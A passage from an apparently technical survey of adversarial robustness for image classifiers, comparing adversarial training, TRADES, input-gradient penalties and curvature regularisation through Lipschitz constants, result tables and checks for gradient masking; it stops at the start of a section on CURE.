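Yang and colleagues compared these training methods by the smoothness of the networks they produce. For n test images x₁, …, xₙ, they defined the empirical local Lipschitz constant as

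(1/n) · Σᵢ max over ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′ᵢ)‖₁ / ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖∞

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in all class outputs, and the denominator is the largest change to any pixel value. A search much like PGD estimated each maximum by taking ten steps of size ε/5 in the direction that increases the ratio.

They do not specify whether f is the vector of scores before the softmax (the logits) or the probabilities after it, but it is almost certainly the logits, in which case the measured constants depend on the scale of the scores. Two probability vectors can differ by at most 2 in l1 norm. For Restricted ImageNet, where ε is 0.005, a ratio measured at the edge of the ball could therefore be at most 400 if f were the probabilities. The reported constant for ordinary training is 32,228. To reach that with probabilities, the search would have had to stop, on average, within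 0.00006 of the clean image, although each of its steps is 0.001 long.

Because the output norm is l1, an attacker who changes the scores by a total of c can reduce the correct class's lead by at most c. If the local Lipschitz constant at an image were exact, the prediction would be safe whenever the margin exceeded the constant times ε.

### What the networks' constants were

The table shows results for a 40-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.031) and a 50-layer residual network on Restricted ImageNet (ε = 0.005). Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack. Robust self-training adds the loss on attacked images to the clean loss, with weight λ. Gradient regularisation penalises the gradient of the loss at clean images, and local linearity regularisation penalises departures of the loss from linearity.

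| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-10 constant | Restricted ImageNet clean | Restricted ImageNet robust | Restricted ImageNet constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (no defence) | 93.8% | 0.0% | 425.7 | 93.5% | 7.9% | 32,228.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 | 88.5% | 62.1% | 886.8 |
| Local linearity regularisation | 91.4% | 22.1% | 94.7 | 93.4% | 52.6% | 4,795.7 |
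| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 83.9% | 41.8% | 23.8 | 91.1% | 81.4% | 394.4 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 | 90.3% | 82.3% | 288.0 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28.0 | 92.3% | 79.9% | 2,144.7 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6% | 46.6% | 22.4 | 90.8% | 82.3% | 396.7 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 200.9 |

Adversarial training lowers the local Lipschitz constant by a factor of 16 on CIFAR-10 and 112 on Restricted ImageNet. TRADES with β = 6 lowers it by factors of 33 and 160, respectively. Multiplying the search result by ε gives the corresponding total score change within the ball. For an average CIFAR-10 test image, this is about 13 for the naturally trained network, about 0.8 for adversarial training, and 0.4 for TRADES with β = 6.

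Smoothness also has diminishing returns. On Restricted ImageNet, raising β from 3 to 6 halves the local Lipschitz constant, but robust accuracy stays the same and clean accuracy falls by almost two percentage points.

Yang and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on MNIST (ε = 0.1). The smaller has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the larger has four convolutional and three fully connected layers.

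| Training method | Smaller network, robust | Smaller network, constant | Larger network, robust | Larger network, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (no defence) | 59.8% | 67.3 | 86.0% | 23.1 |
| Gradient regularisation | 91.0% | 26.1 | 93.7% | 20.3 |
| Local linearity regularisation | 92.1% | 30.4 | 95.1% | 9.8 |
| Adversarial training | 97.2% | 8.8 | 98.0% | 6.1 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 96.6% | 9.7 | 98.1% | 4.7 |
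| TRADES, β = 3 | 96.7% | 7.8 | 98.5% | 2.1 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 93.7% | 2.9 | 98.7% | 1.4 |

The larger network is smoother and more robust under every method. The β = 6 row shows the effect of limited capacity. The smaller network no longer fit even its clean training images well (97.5% accuracy, against 99.98% with adversarial training), and its robust accuracy was three points lower than at β = 3. The larger network reached a lower constant and still had 99.6% training accuracy. These results agree with Mądry and colleagues' argument that robust boundaries need more capacity, but they compare only two networks, which differ in more than width.

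### Equal constants, unequal robustness

On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 produce almost the same local Lipschitz constant, 28.5 and 28.0, but their robust accuracies are 21.3% and 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 has a constant more than twice that of gradient regularisation, yet its robust accuracy is nearly 18 points higher. A reviewer of the paper by Yang and colleagues cited exceptions like these, including the small MNIST network with β = 6, as reasons to doubt the claimed link between smoothness and robustness.

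Most of these exceptions are less puzzling when we consider the margin. Yang and colleagues' lemma for two classes assumes that the function has a local constant of at most 1/r around the image, and that its value at the image is at least 1 in absolute value and has the correct sign. The tables report only the constant. Two networks with a constant of 28 both need a margin of about 0.87 at ε = 0.031, but if one typically has margins of 2 and the other margins of 0.5, their robust accuracies will be very different.

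This explanation for gradient regularisation is a conjecture, because Yang and colleagues did not publish margins, but the training results support it. The network trained with gradient regularisation classified only 94.9% of its clean training images correctly, compared with 99.8% for the adversarially trained one. UCSD ML's *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness* (2020), the post accompanying the paper, also suggests that underfitting may be the cause. A constant function is the extreme case of underfitting, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) cites it as a reason not to treat a small Lipschitz constant as evidence of robustness.

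The formula also adds noise to the comparison. If a perturbation raises all ten scores by the same amount, no prediction changes, but the numerator includes the shift ten times. CLEVER, a method by Weng and colleagues that *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes, avoids this problem by estimating the local constant of the difference between the predicted class's score and a rival's, which an attacker has to overcome. It samples gradient norms around the image and extrapolates to the maximum with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

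Networks with the same mean local Lipschitz constant can differ in robust accuracy. For example, a network with a constant of 5 on most images and 200 on a few can have the same mean as a network with a constant of 25 on every image.

### Robust on the training images, less so on new ones

The smoothest networks have the largest gaps between training and test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network withstands attack on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of test images, a gap of about 50 points. For TRADES with β = 6, the figures are 91% and 48.6%. The gap in clean accuracy is also larger, at 14 to 16 points for these methods compared with 6 for natural training.

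Gradient regularisation fails in a different way. Its robust accuracy is about 25% on the training images and 21% on the test images, so the gap is small, but the network never became robust even on the images it was trained on. A local Lipschitz constant of 28 can therefore belong to a network that generalises badly or to one that hardly fitted the robust objective.

On Restricted ImageNet, where the radius is much smaller, the gap in robust accuracy is only 8 points for adversarial training and 5 for TRADES with β = 6.

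Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step to reduce overfitting. Dropping 20% of units gave mixed results on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Robust accuracy without → with dropout | Constant | Gap between training and test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 43.5% → 43.1% | 26.2 → 31.6 | 49.9 → 44.1 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 41.8% → 40.2% | 23.8 → 34.5 | 43.5 → 33.1 |
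| TRADES, β = 3 | 46.6% → 49.0% | 22.4 → 14.7 | 47.7 → 35.0 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 48.6% → 52.3% | 13.1 → 8.1 | 42.7 → 26.5 |

Dropout narrowed the gap for all four methods, but only TRADES became both smoother and more robust. For adversarial training and robust self-training, the local Lipschitz constant rose and robust accuracy fell slightly. This contradicts a summary in the paper, which states that dropout lowers the constant for all methods. On SVHN, dropping 50% of units did benefit all the robust training methods. For example, the robust accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 rose from 54.4% to 62.4%, and its constant halved.

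These gaps partly reflect the training recipe. Yang and colleagues used no weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and report a single run per setting. They also cite Rice and colleagues, who found that adversarial training overfits and that, of the remedies they tried, only early stopping helped. RobustBench lists a network from that work at 53.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored almost ten points lower under a weaker attack, though it is also narrower.

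### Why the estimate is only a lower bound

The ten-step search checks only a few points in each ball, so it can miss the steepest change. Computing the local constant exactly is NP-complete, according to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), so for large networks the options are estimates like this one or upper bounds that may be loose.

Gradient masking could distort the tables because the Lipschitz search and the PGD attack both follow gradients, here with ten steps of size ε/5. If a network's gradients are uninformative, the search underestimates the Lipschitz constant and the attack overestimates robust accuracy. The correlation between smoothness and robustness could then be partly an artefact. Another reviewer objected that a 10-step PGD attack cannot represent true robustness.

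Yang and colleagues repeated their experiments with a stronger attack, which runs 20 steps against each possible wrong class. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 43.5% to 42.1% for adversarial training and from 48.6% to 46.1% for TRADES with β = 6, which suggests little gradient masking. Local linearity regularisation fell from 22.1% to 14.6%. It had been slightly ahead of gradient regularisation but now fell behind it, at 14.6% against 19.2%, as their local Lipschitz constants would predict. This result probably understates the method, since Yang and colleagues used their own implementation. RobustBench lists a network by the method's inventors at 52.8% under AutoAttack.

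The published networks for the two main methods also remain robust under AutoAttack. On RobustBench, the network from Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.0%, close to the 45.8% they had reported, and the TRADES network has 53.1%.

### Larger networks and transformers

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the l1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet validation images for three architectures, including the base and large Swin vision transformers (Swin-B and Swin-L). The attack radius was 4/255.

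| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Mean gradient norm | Mean where PGD failed | Mean where PGD succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.4% | 0.0% | 3,013 | 0.03 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 64.0% | 35.0% | 56.8 | 11.8 | 86.8 |
| Swin-B | Standard | 84.8% | 0.0% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.9% | 56.2% | 37.4 | 11.0 | 75.9 |
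| Swin-L | Standard | 86.1% | 0.0% | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 78.5% | 59.6% | 33.7 | 7.1 | 75.6 |

Adversarial training reduced the gradient by a factor of 53 to 104, so the effect Yang and colleagues saw in convolutional networks also appears in transformers on full ImageNet. The adversarially trained Swin-L is slightly smoother and more robust than Swin-B. Within each adversarially trained network, the gradient is 7 to 11 times larger on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. Some of that difference may reflect confidence rather than smoothness, because the gradient also grows with p − y.

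A gradient measured only at the clean image can be misleading, as the standard ResNet-50 shows. The network withstood a 10-step PGD attack on 0.25% of the images (about 25). Those images had a mean gradient norm of 0.03, about a hundred thousand times smaller than that of the rest, so by the first-order formula they should have been extremely robust. But AutoAttack fooled the network on all of them. The likely cause is that a very confident prediction makes p − y almost zero, which makes the cross-entropy gradient almost zero too.

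A gradient search can miss steep regions, but a certified upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant holds for every point in the ball. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes such bounds and compares a conventionally trained network with one trained with a penalty on its Jacobian. The penalised network had smaller bounds at every radius tested, from 1/256 to 1/2, and attacks on it succeeded less often. This supports the link between local smoothness and robustness, though the comparison didn't include an adversarially trained network.

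*Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) suggests that adversarial training does not make networks as smooth as they could be. It remaps a layer's inputs into a narrower range, which lowers the layer's "empirical Lipschitz constant", its constant over the inputs that real data produce. Applying this remapping to networks that are already adversarially trained improves their robustness with little extra computation.

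### The best robust accuracy so far

As of April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%, reached by a network from Bartoldson and colleagues with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. This is the network for which people and GPT-4 relabelled the successful attacks. It is a 94-layer wide residual network trained on the original dataset and 300 million synthetic images.

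Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test images, which suggests that extra data should help. The leaderboard is consistent with this. With the same 28-layer wide residual architecture, one entry reached 60.7% with 1 million synthetic images and a later one reached 67.3% with 20 million. The later entry also used a better image generator, so the additional images do not explain the whole difference.

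One entry, MeanSparse, has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%. It adds an operation to the features of Bartoldson and colleagues' network after training. But an attack that replaces this operation with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients lowers the score to 73.10%, below that of the original network. Another defence on the list adds a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% when attackers also tried perturbations computed on the existing network.

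## Penalising the input gradient instead of training on attacks

Adversarial training flattens the loss around each image, but it has to search for an attack on every image at every training step. A cheaper method skips the search and adds the size of the input gradient to the loss:

minimise over θ the average of [ loss(x) + λ · ‖∇ₓ loss(x)‖ ]

Here ∇ₓ loss(x) is the gradient g from the previous section. The weight λ sets how much accuracy training gives up for a flatter loss. The method computes every gradient at a clean image, so the network never trains on a perturbed one.

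### Which norm matches which attack

As the previous section showed, an l-infinity attack of radius ε raises the loss by about ε times the l1 norm of g. An l2 attack raises it by about ε times the l2 norm, because the best perturbation of a given length points along g. In each case, the gradient norm is the dual of the norm that bounds the attack. If g = (3, 4), the l-infinity attack raises the loss by about 7ε and the l2 attack by about 5ε. Penalising the dual norm with λ = ε makes the objective a first-order approximation of adversarial training at radius ε.

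Some versions square the norm. Finlay and Oberman, in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derive the square from an attacker who has no fixed radius but pays a price for long perturbations. Say a perturbation of length t costs t²/(2s), where a larger s means a cheaper attack. If G is the dual norm of the gradient and C is the largest curvature of the loss, the attacker's net gain is at most

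t · G + ½ · C · t² − t²/(2s)

The largest value of this over t is s · G² / (2(1 − s · C)), provided that s is below 1/C. A penalty on G² therefore limits what such an attacker can gain, but only if the loss is smooth and its curvature is not too large for the attack being considered. The effect of the squared penalty on the weights grows with G, so it acts mostly on images where the loss is steep, while a penalty on the plain norm acts about as strongly on images where the loss is flat.

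### Differentiating through a gradient

Updating the weights requires differentiating the penalty, which already contains a derivative. In a model with one weight w, an input x and the loss ½(wx − y)², the derivative of the loss with respect to the input is w(wx − y), and the penalty is the square of this. Differentiating the penalty with respect to w gives 2w(wx − y)(2wx − y).

In double backpropagation, the software backpropagates from the loss to the pixels, records that computation, and then backpropagates through the record to the weights. Drucker and Le Cun introduced the method in the early 1990s to help networks generalise, long before adversarial examples became a concern.

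Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, adopted the input gradient penalty as a defence. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST (images of letters in many typefaces), penalising the squared l2 norm of the cross-entropy gradient. The penalty slightly more than doubled training time per batch, while adversarial training with a one-step attack increased it by a factor closer to 3.

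Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their penalised networks resisted attacks computed on other networks, often better than adversarially trained networks did when the perturbations were large. But they concede that the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to attacks computed from the networks' own gradients, which are the standard test today. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training worked better than either alone. The accuracy tests used single-step attacks, so they are weak evidence of how the networks would hold up against an attack like PGD.

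### Replacing the second derivative by a finite difference

Finlay and Oberman avoid double backpropagation by measuring the slope with a small step. Let d be the gradient scaled to length 1, and h a small step size. Then

‖∇ₓ loss(x)‖₂² ≈ ( (loss(x + h·d) − loss(x)) / h )²

If the loss is 0.50 at the image and 0.53 after a step of h = 0.01, the slope is 3 and the squared norm is about 9. The first backward pass finds d. The algorithm then holds d fixed and computes the derivative with respect to the weights with a second, ordinary backward pass. For l-infinity attacks, d becomes the sign of the gradient divided by √N, where N is the number of input values. The formula then approximates the squared l1 norm divided by N, and the factor 1/N can be included in λ. This method was about 50% faster than double backpropagation on networks of CIFAR-10 size.

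The finite-difference penalty also discourages curvature, which Finlay and Oberman count as an advantage. If the loss curves upwards between x and x + h·d, the formula includes some of that rise. This effect reaches only a very short distance from x. In the l-infinity version, h = 0.01 moves each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values by 0.00018, about 1/174 of the usual 8/255 attack limit if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

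They compared the squared l1 penalty with 7-step adversarial training using a ResNeXt-34, a residual network, on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images, where an attacked image counts as correct only if all four attacks failed.

| Training | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 8/255 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
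| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as better by about five points. That is true at 8/255 when comparing with the network trained at 2/255. The network trained for the larger radius is almost 13 points ahead, although its clean accuracy is seven points lower.

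On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 with the squared l2 penalty in about 33 hours on four consumer GPUs, compared with 20 hours without a defence. With λ = 1, the network's five highest scores included the correct class for 89.7% of clean images, 47.2% at an l-infinity radius of 2/255 and 4.1% at 8/255. The average l2 distance to the nearest adversarial example they found rose from 0.55 to 1.75. They did not compare these results with an adversarially trained ImageNet network because multi-step training would have taken too long.

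### Robustness bounds from the gradient

The same work uses a loss equal to minus the margin M, so an image is misclassified when the loss rises above zero. If L is the Lipschitz constant of this loss, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least M / L. This is the margin certificate without the √2, because L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin itself.

A global L ignores how flat the loss may be near a particular image, so Finlay and Oberman add a bound based on the gradient at that image. Let ω(ε) be the most by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation after a perturbation of size ε or less. No perturbation shorter than ε can change the prediction if

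(M − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ₓ loss(x)‖ ≥ ε

where the norm is again the dual one. Suppose the margin is 0.5, the gradient norm is 10 and the radius is 8/255, or 0.031. If ω is 0.1, the left side is 0.04 and the image is safe. If ω is 0.3, the left side is 0.02 and the guarantee is gone, although the gradient has not changed. A robust network therefore needs a large margin and a loss that stays nearly linear, as well as a small gradient, and the penalty acts directly only on the gradient.

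In practice these bounds are not certificates, because no one can compute L or ω exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimate both from samples with extreme value theory. In l-infinity, the bound based on L was useless, since it allowed an error of 100% at every radius. The bound based on ω gave plausible numbers, but some were too low. For the CIFAR-10 network with λ = 1, it gave a maximum error of 55.3% at radius 8/255, while attacks reached 58.7%.

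### The ImageNet result with a transformer

For several years these penalties looked clearly inferior to adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that the networks were to blame, more than the penalty. They took a Swin-B transformer that already classified ImageNet well and trained it for 100 epochs on

0.8 · loss(x) + 1.2 · (ε / σ) · ‖∇ₓ loss(x)‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Dividing the objective by 0.8 gives the penalty a weight of 1.5 · ε / σ, so to first order this is adversarial training at a radius of 6/255. They used double backpropagation and no finite differences.

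The table compares this network with one trained ordinarily and one trained adversarially on 3-step PGD attacks. Attacked accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, and a pass is one forward or one backward run through the network.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 5 | 1.85 |
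| Adversarial (PGD-3) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 8 | 2.94 |

The penalty reaches 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the compute. Adversarial training needs more compute because each of its three attack steps takes two passes, and the weight update takes two more. Training with the penalty still takes about two and a half times as long as ordinary training.

The gap is 0.4 and 1.2 points at the smaller radii, against 4.5 at 4/255. The comparison at the smaller radii somewhat favours the penalty, since the adversarially trained network was trained for 4/255 and one trained for a smaller radius might do better there. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the weight on the ordinary loss to 0.6 increased robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

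Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with an 18-layer residual network. The penalty gave 77.7% clean accuracy and 39.6% under AutoAttack, and adversarial training gave 69.8% and 42.1%. The adversarial training baseline is weak, since the much older network from Mądry and colleagues has higher clean and AutoAttack accuracy, though it is also larger. So the 2.5-point gap under AutoAttack probably understates what adversarial training can do.

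### Why smooth activations matter

To test their explanation, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in an ImageNet ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, which resemble the ReLU but bend gradually and have no kink. They fine-tuned each network for three epochs to recover its accuracy, then trained copies of it for 50 epochs with each method. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

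| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Replacing ReLUs with a smooth activation raises robust accuracy by one or two points under adversarial training, but by more than 23 points under the gradient penalty. With ReLUs, the penalised network failed to fit the objective at all, and even its clean accuracy collapsed.

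The reason is that training has to differentiate the input gradient again, this time with respect to the parameters. For a single unit that outputs ReLU(wx + b), the slope with respect to x is w when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Lowering b far enough would switch the unit off and remove the slope, but the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero on either side of the kink, so double backpropagation gives b no signal from this unit's slope. With a GeLU, the slope shrinks gradually as b falls, so training can reduce it by lowering b. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out more generally that the gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce it.

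The method can work with ReLUs. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks used them and reached 41.3% at 8/255, while the gradient-regularised network of Yang and colleagues reached 21.3%. Differences in the penalty's strength, the attacks or the training recipe could explain the gap, but no experiment has separated these factors. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training collapsed even on smooth networks with a non-adaptive optimiser or too high a learning rate at the start, when the gradient norm changes fastest.

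In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) studied how sharply an activation should bend for adversarial training. They used a family of activations with adjustable curvature on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and was lower outside that range, though they ran each setting only once. The largest second derivative is 0.5 for the SiLU and about 0.8 for the GeLU, both far below that range. Yu and colleagues did not test gradient penalties, and the best curvature for those may be different because double backpropagation depends directly on the second derivative.

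### What happens away from the clean image

On clean images, the loss is almost equally smooth for the two robust Swin transformers. The average l2 norm of the loss gradient is 0.31 for both, against 28.7 after ordinary training, and the average curvature of the loss is 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. But Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradient and curvature rose faster in the penalised network along the path from each clean image to an attacked version. They also measured how far the loss departs from linearity between random points within 4/255 of an image, and the average error was more than twice as large with the penalty as with adversarial training.

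They suggest that the penalised network overfits to the clean images, which would mean that it learns to be flat just at the points where the penalty is applied. ω(ε) describes this weakness, which matters more as the radius grows. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the gap between the two networks widened with the radius but stayed below ten points up to 32/255.

Computing the penalty away from the clean images helped slightly. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 4/255 to the images raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.66% to 52.04%. In another test, penalising the gradient at attacked images for one epoch, starting from the adversarially trained network, raised this accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49%. Both gains are too small to mean much without repeated runs. Penalising the curvature itself is the more direct remedy.

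### Checking for gradient masking

Small gradients can come from gradient masking as well as from robustness, so a network trained with a gradient penalty may only appear robust. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw this kind of masking with defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one. On MNIST and notMNIST, the gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and the attack returned the image unchanged. Perturbations computed on other networks still fooled the distilled network.

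Finlay and Oberman guarded against this by running three attacks alongside PGD: the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises a margin instead of the cross-entropy loss; the Boundary attack, which uses no gradients; and the LogBarrier attack, which does not rely on local information. PGD found the closest adversarial example on most images, but one of the other attacks found it on a significant share.

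They also applied randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives an l2 guarantee from the vote. At radius 0.25, it certified 53% of test images for their penalised CIFAR-10 network and 10% for the undefended one, which is no better than chance. Networks trained for smoothing reached 60% and 74%. The guarantee covers the vote rather than the network itself, but a network that was flat only at the exact clean images would be unlikely to do this well on noisy copies.

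Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack and attacks aimed at specific wrong classes, and added several checks on the main Swin transformer. Doubling the number of steps in the gradient-based attacks raised their success by only 0.02 points, and an extended version of AutoAttack with other loss functions raised it by 0.08. The penalised network kept 63.6% accuracy against attacks computed on the adversarially trained network, but only 54% against the same kind of attack computed on its own gradients. If its gradients were masked, the attacks computed on the other network would probably have worked better than those computed on its own. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the attack radius grew, as it should when attacks work. These checks make gradient masking an unlikely explanation for the result, although none of them was an attack designed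 specifically to defeat this penalty.

### Constraining the direction instead of the size

The gradients of robust networks are concentrated on the edges of objects, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer to align the gradient of a class score with the edges in the image, without penalising the gradient's size. It reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 76.8% clean accuracy, so alignment alone gave about 60% of the robustness of adversarial training. The method is fragile, however. When they used the absolute value of the gradient instead, the network learned a shortcut in which its gradient had the right magnitude along the edges but flipped sign from pixel to pixel, and it was not robust.

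*DeepDefense* (2025) also constrains direction, but trains the loss gradient to point along the input vector. Any perturbation at right angles to the input then leaves the loss unchanged to first order. Like the gradient penalty, this guarantee ignores curvature. It also does not cover perturbations that make the whole image slightly brighter or darker by scaling its pixel values.

### Cheaper rivals and later extensions

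The ImageNet result still appears to rest on one group's experiments, and later work mostly bears on it indirectly. The penalty's computational advantage over adversarial training depends on comparing it with a three-step attack. Training on a one-step attack takes four passes per batch, one fewer than the penalty, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly learns to resist the one-step attack while losing all resistance to stronger ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw this in a Swin transformer, which at one point had 52% accuracy under the one-step attack and under 10% against 100-step PGD. Their penalised network never collapsed in this way.

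*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a better choice of norm for the single step can prevent the collapse. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain one-step training ended with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the modified version reached 42.4%, with 79.8% clean accuracy. The penalty is therefore no longer the only option that needs little compute, but these results don't show which method is better, because the 42.4% came from a wide residual network much larger than the one that reached 39.6% with the penalty.

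*RobustVLA* (2025) extends the penalty beyond image classification to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. It penalises the squared gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to the observation, and caps the penalty to keep it from becoming too large. Above the cap, the penalty's derivative is zero, so it provides no training signal when the model is steepest.

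Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, do not use input gradients. At each layer of a ReLU network, they take the difference between the values after and before the activation and pass it through the remaining layers with the activations left out. This gives a set of directions in which the scores can shift, and training penalises the network if a shift along them would change its prediction. The method takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps per epoch, about a ninth of what 40-step adversarial training takes.

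Their experiments cover only MNIST. The method matched 3-step adversarial training up to an l2 radius of 2% of the image's norm, and 40-step training up to 1.2%, but fell behind at larger radii. An MNIST digit has an l2 norm of roughly 9, so 2% is a radius of about 0.2. This is an easy test, since their undefended network still classified 88.4% of the digits correctly under AutoAttack at 7.5%, a radius almost four times as large.

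## Penalising curvature and layer norms instead of training on attacks

An input gradient penalty flattens the loss at each training image, but the loss can still curve upwards a short distance away. CURE (2018) and LLR (2019) penalise this curvature. Parseval networks (2017) instead constrain the weights of every hidden layer, which limits their steepness across the whole input space.

### How curvature shortens the distance to an attack

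Adding a curvature term to the linear formula for the loss gives

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ

Here g is the input gradient, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, and ν is the largest of them.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used this expansion to bound the l2 length r of the shortest perturbation that fools a two-class classifier. The classifier errs when the loss exceeds a threshold, which is log 2 for the logistic loss. Let c be the amount by which the loss at x falls short of the threshold. A perturbation of length r raises the loss by at most ‖g‖ · r + ½ν · r², so it can fool the classifier only if this sum reaches c. Solving for r gives

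r ≥ (‖g‖ / ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖²) − 1 )

Suppose c is 0.5 and the gradient norm is 1. If the loss has no curvature (ν = 0), the shortest attack has length 0.5. The bound falls to 0.23 at ν = 10 and 0.09 at ν = 100. A perfect gradient penalty would reduce the gradient at the clean image to zero, and the bound would become √(2c/ν). At ν = 100, this would raise the bound only from 0.09 to 0.10.

There is also an upper bound, which replaces ‖g‖ with the component of g in the direction of greatest curvature. The two bounds are equal if g points exactly in that direction. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the two directions averaged 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on attacked images, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The bounds are therefore fairly tight for robust networks, but they hold only as far as the quadratic approximation does, so they aren't certificates.

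### Adversarial training flattens the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a trained 18-layer residual network on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. They computed the Hessian's eigenvalues at 100 test images before and after. Before fine-tuning, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were small. Afterwards, the large ones were much smaller.

For a ReLU network, the exact Hessian of the scores is zero almost everywhere, so it carries no information about the bends at the kinks. They therefore measured how much the gradient changes over a finite step h in a direction z:

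Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

The flatter loss also made 20-step PGD only slightly stronger than a one-step attack, because on a nearly linear surface one gradient step already achieves most of the possible increase in loss. At an l-infinity radius of 4/255, the original network classified 38.0% of images correctly under the one-step attack and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. The fine-tuned network scored 61.0% and 56.9%.

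The loss's curvature depends partly on the scale of the scores, but the shape of the decision boundary does not. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary's curvature directly on CIFAR-10 with a method that corrects errors in earlier estimates. At boundary points near 50 correctly classified test images, adversarially trained networks had flatter boundaries than ordinary ones. The difference was larger along the directions that attacks use than along random ones, which suggests that a curvature penalty need not cover every direction. The training method affected curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

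### CURE

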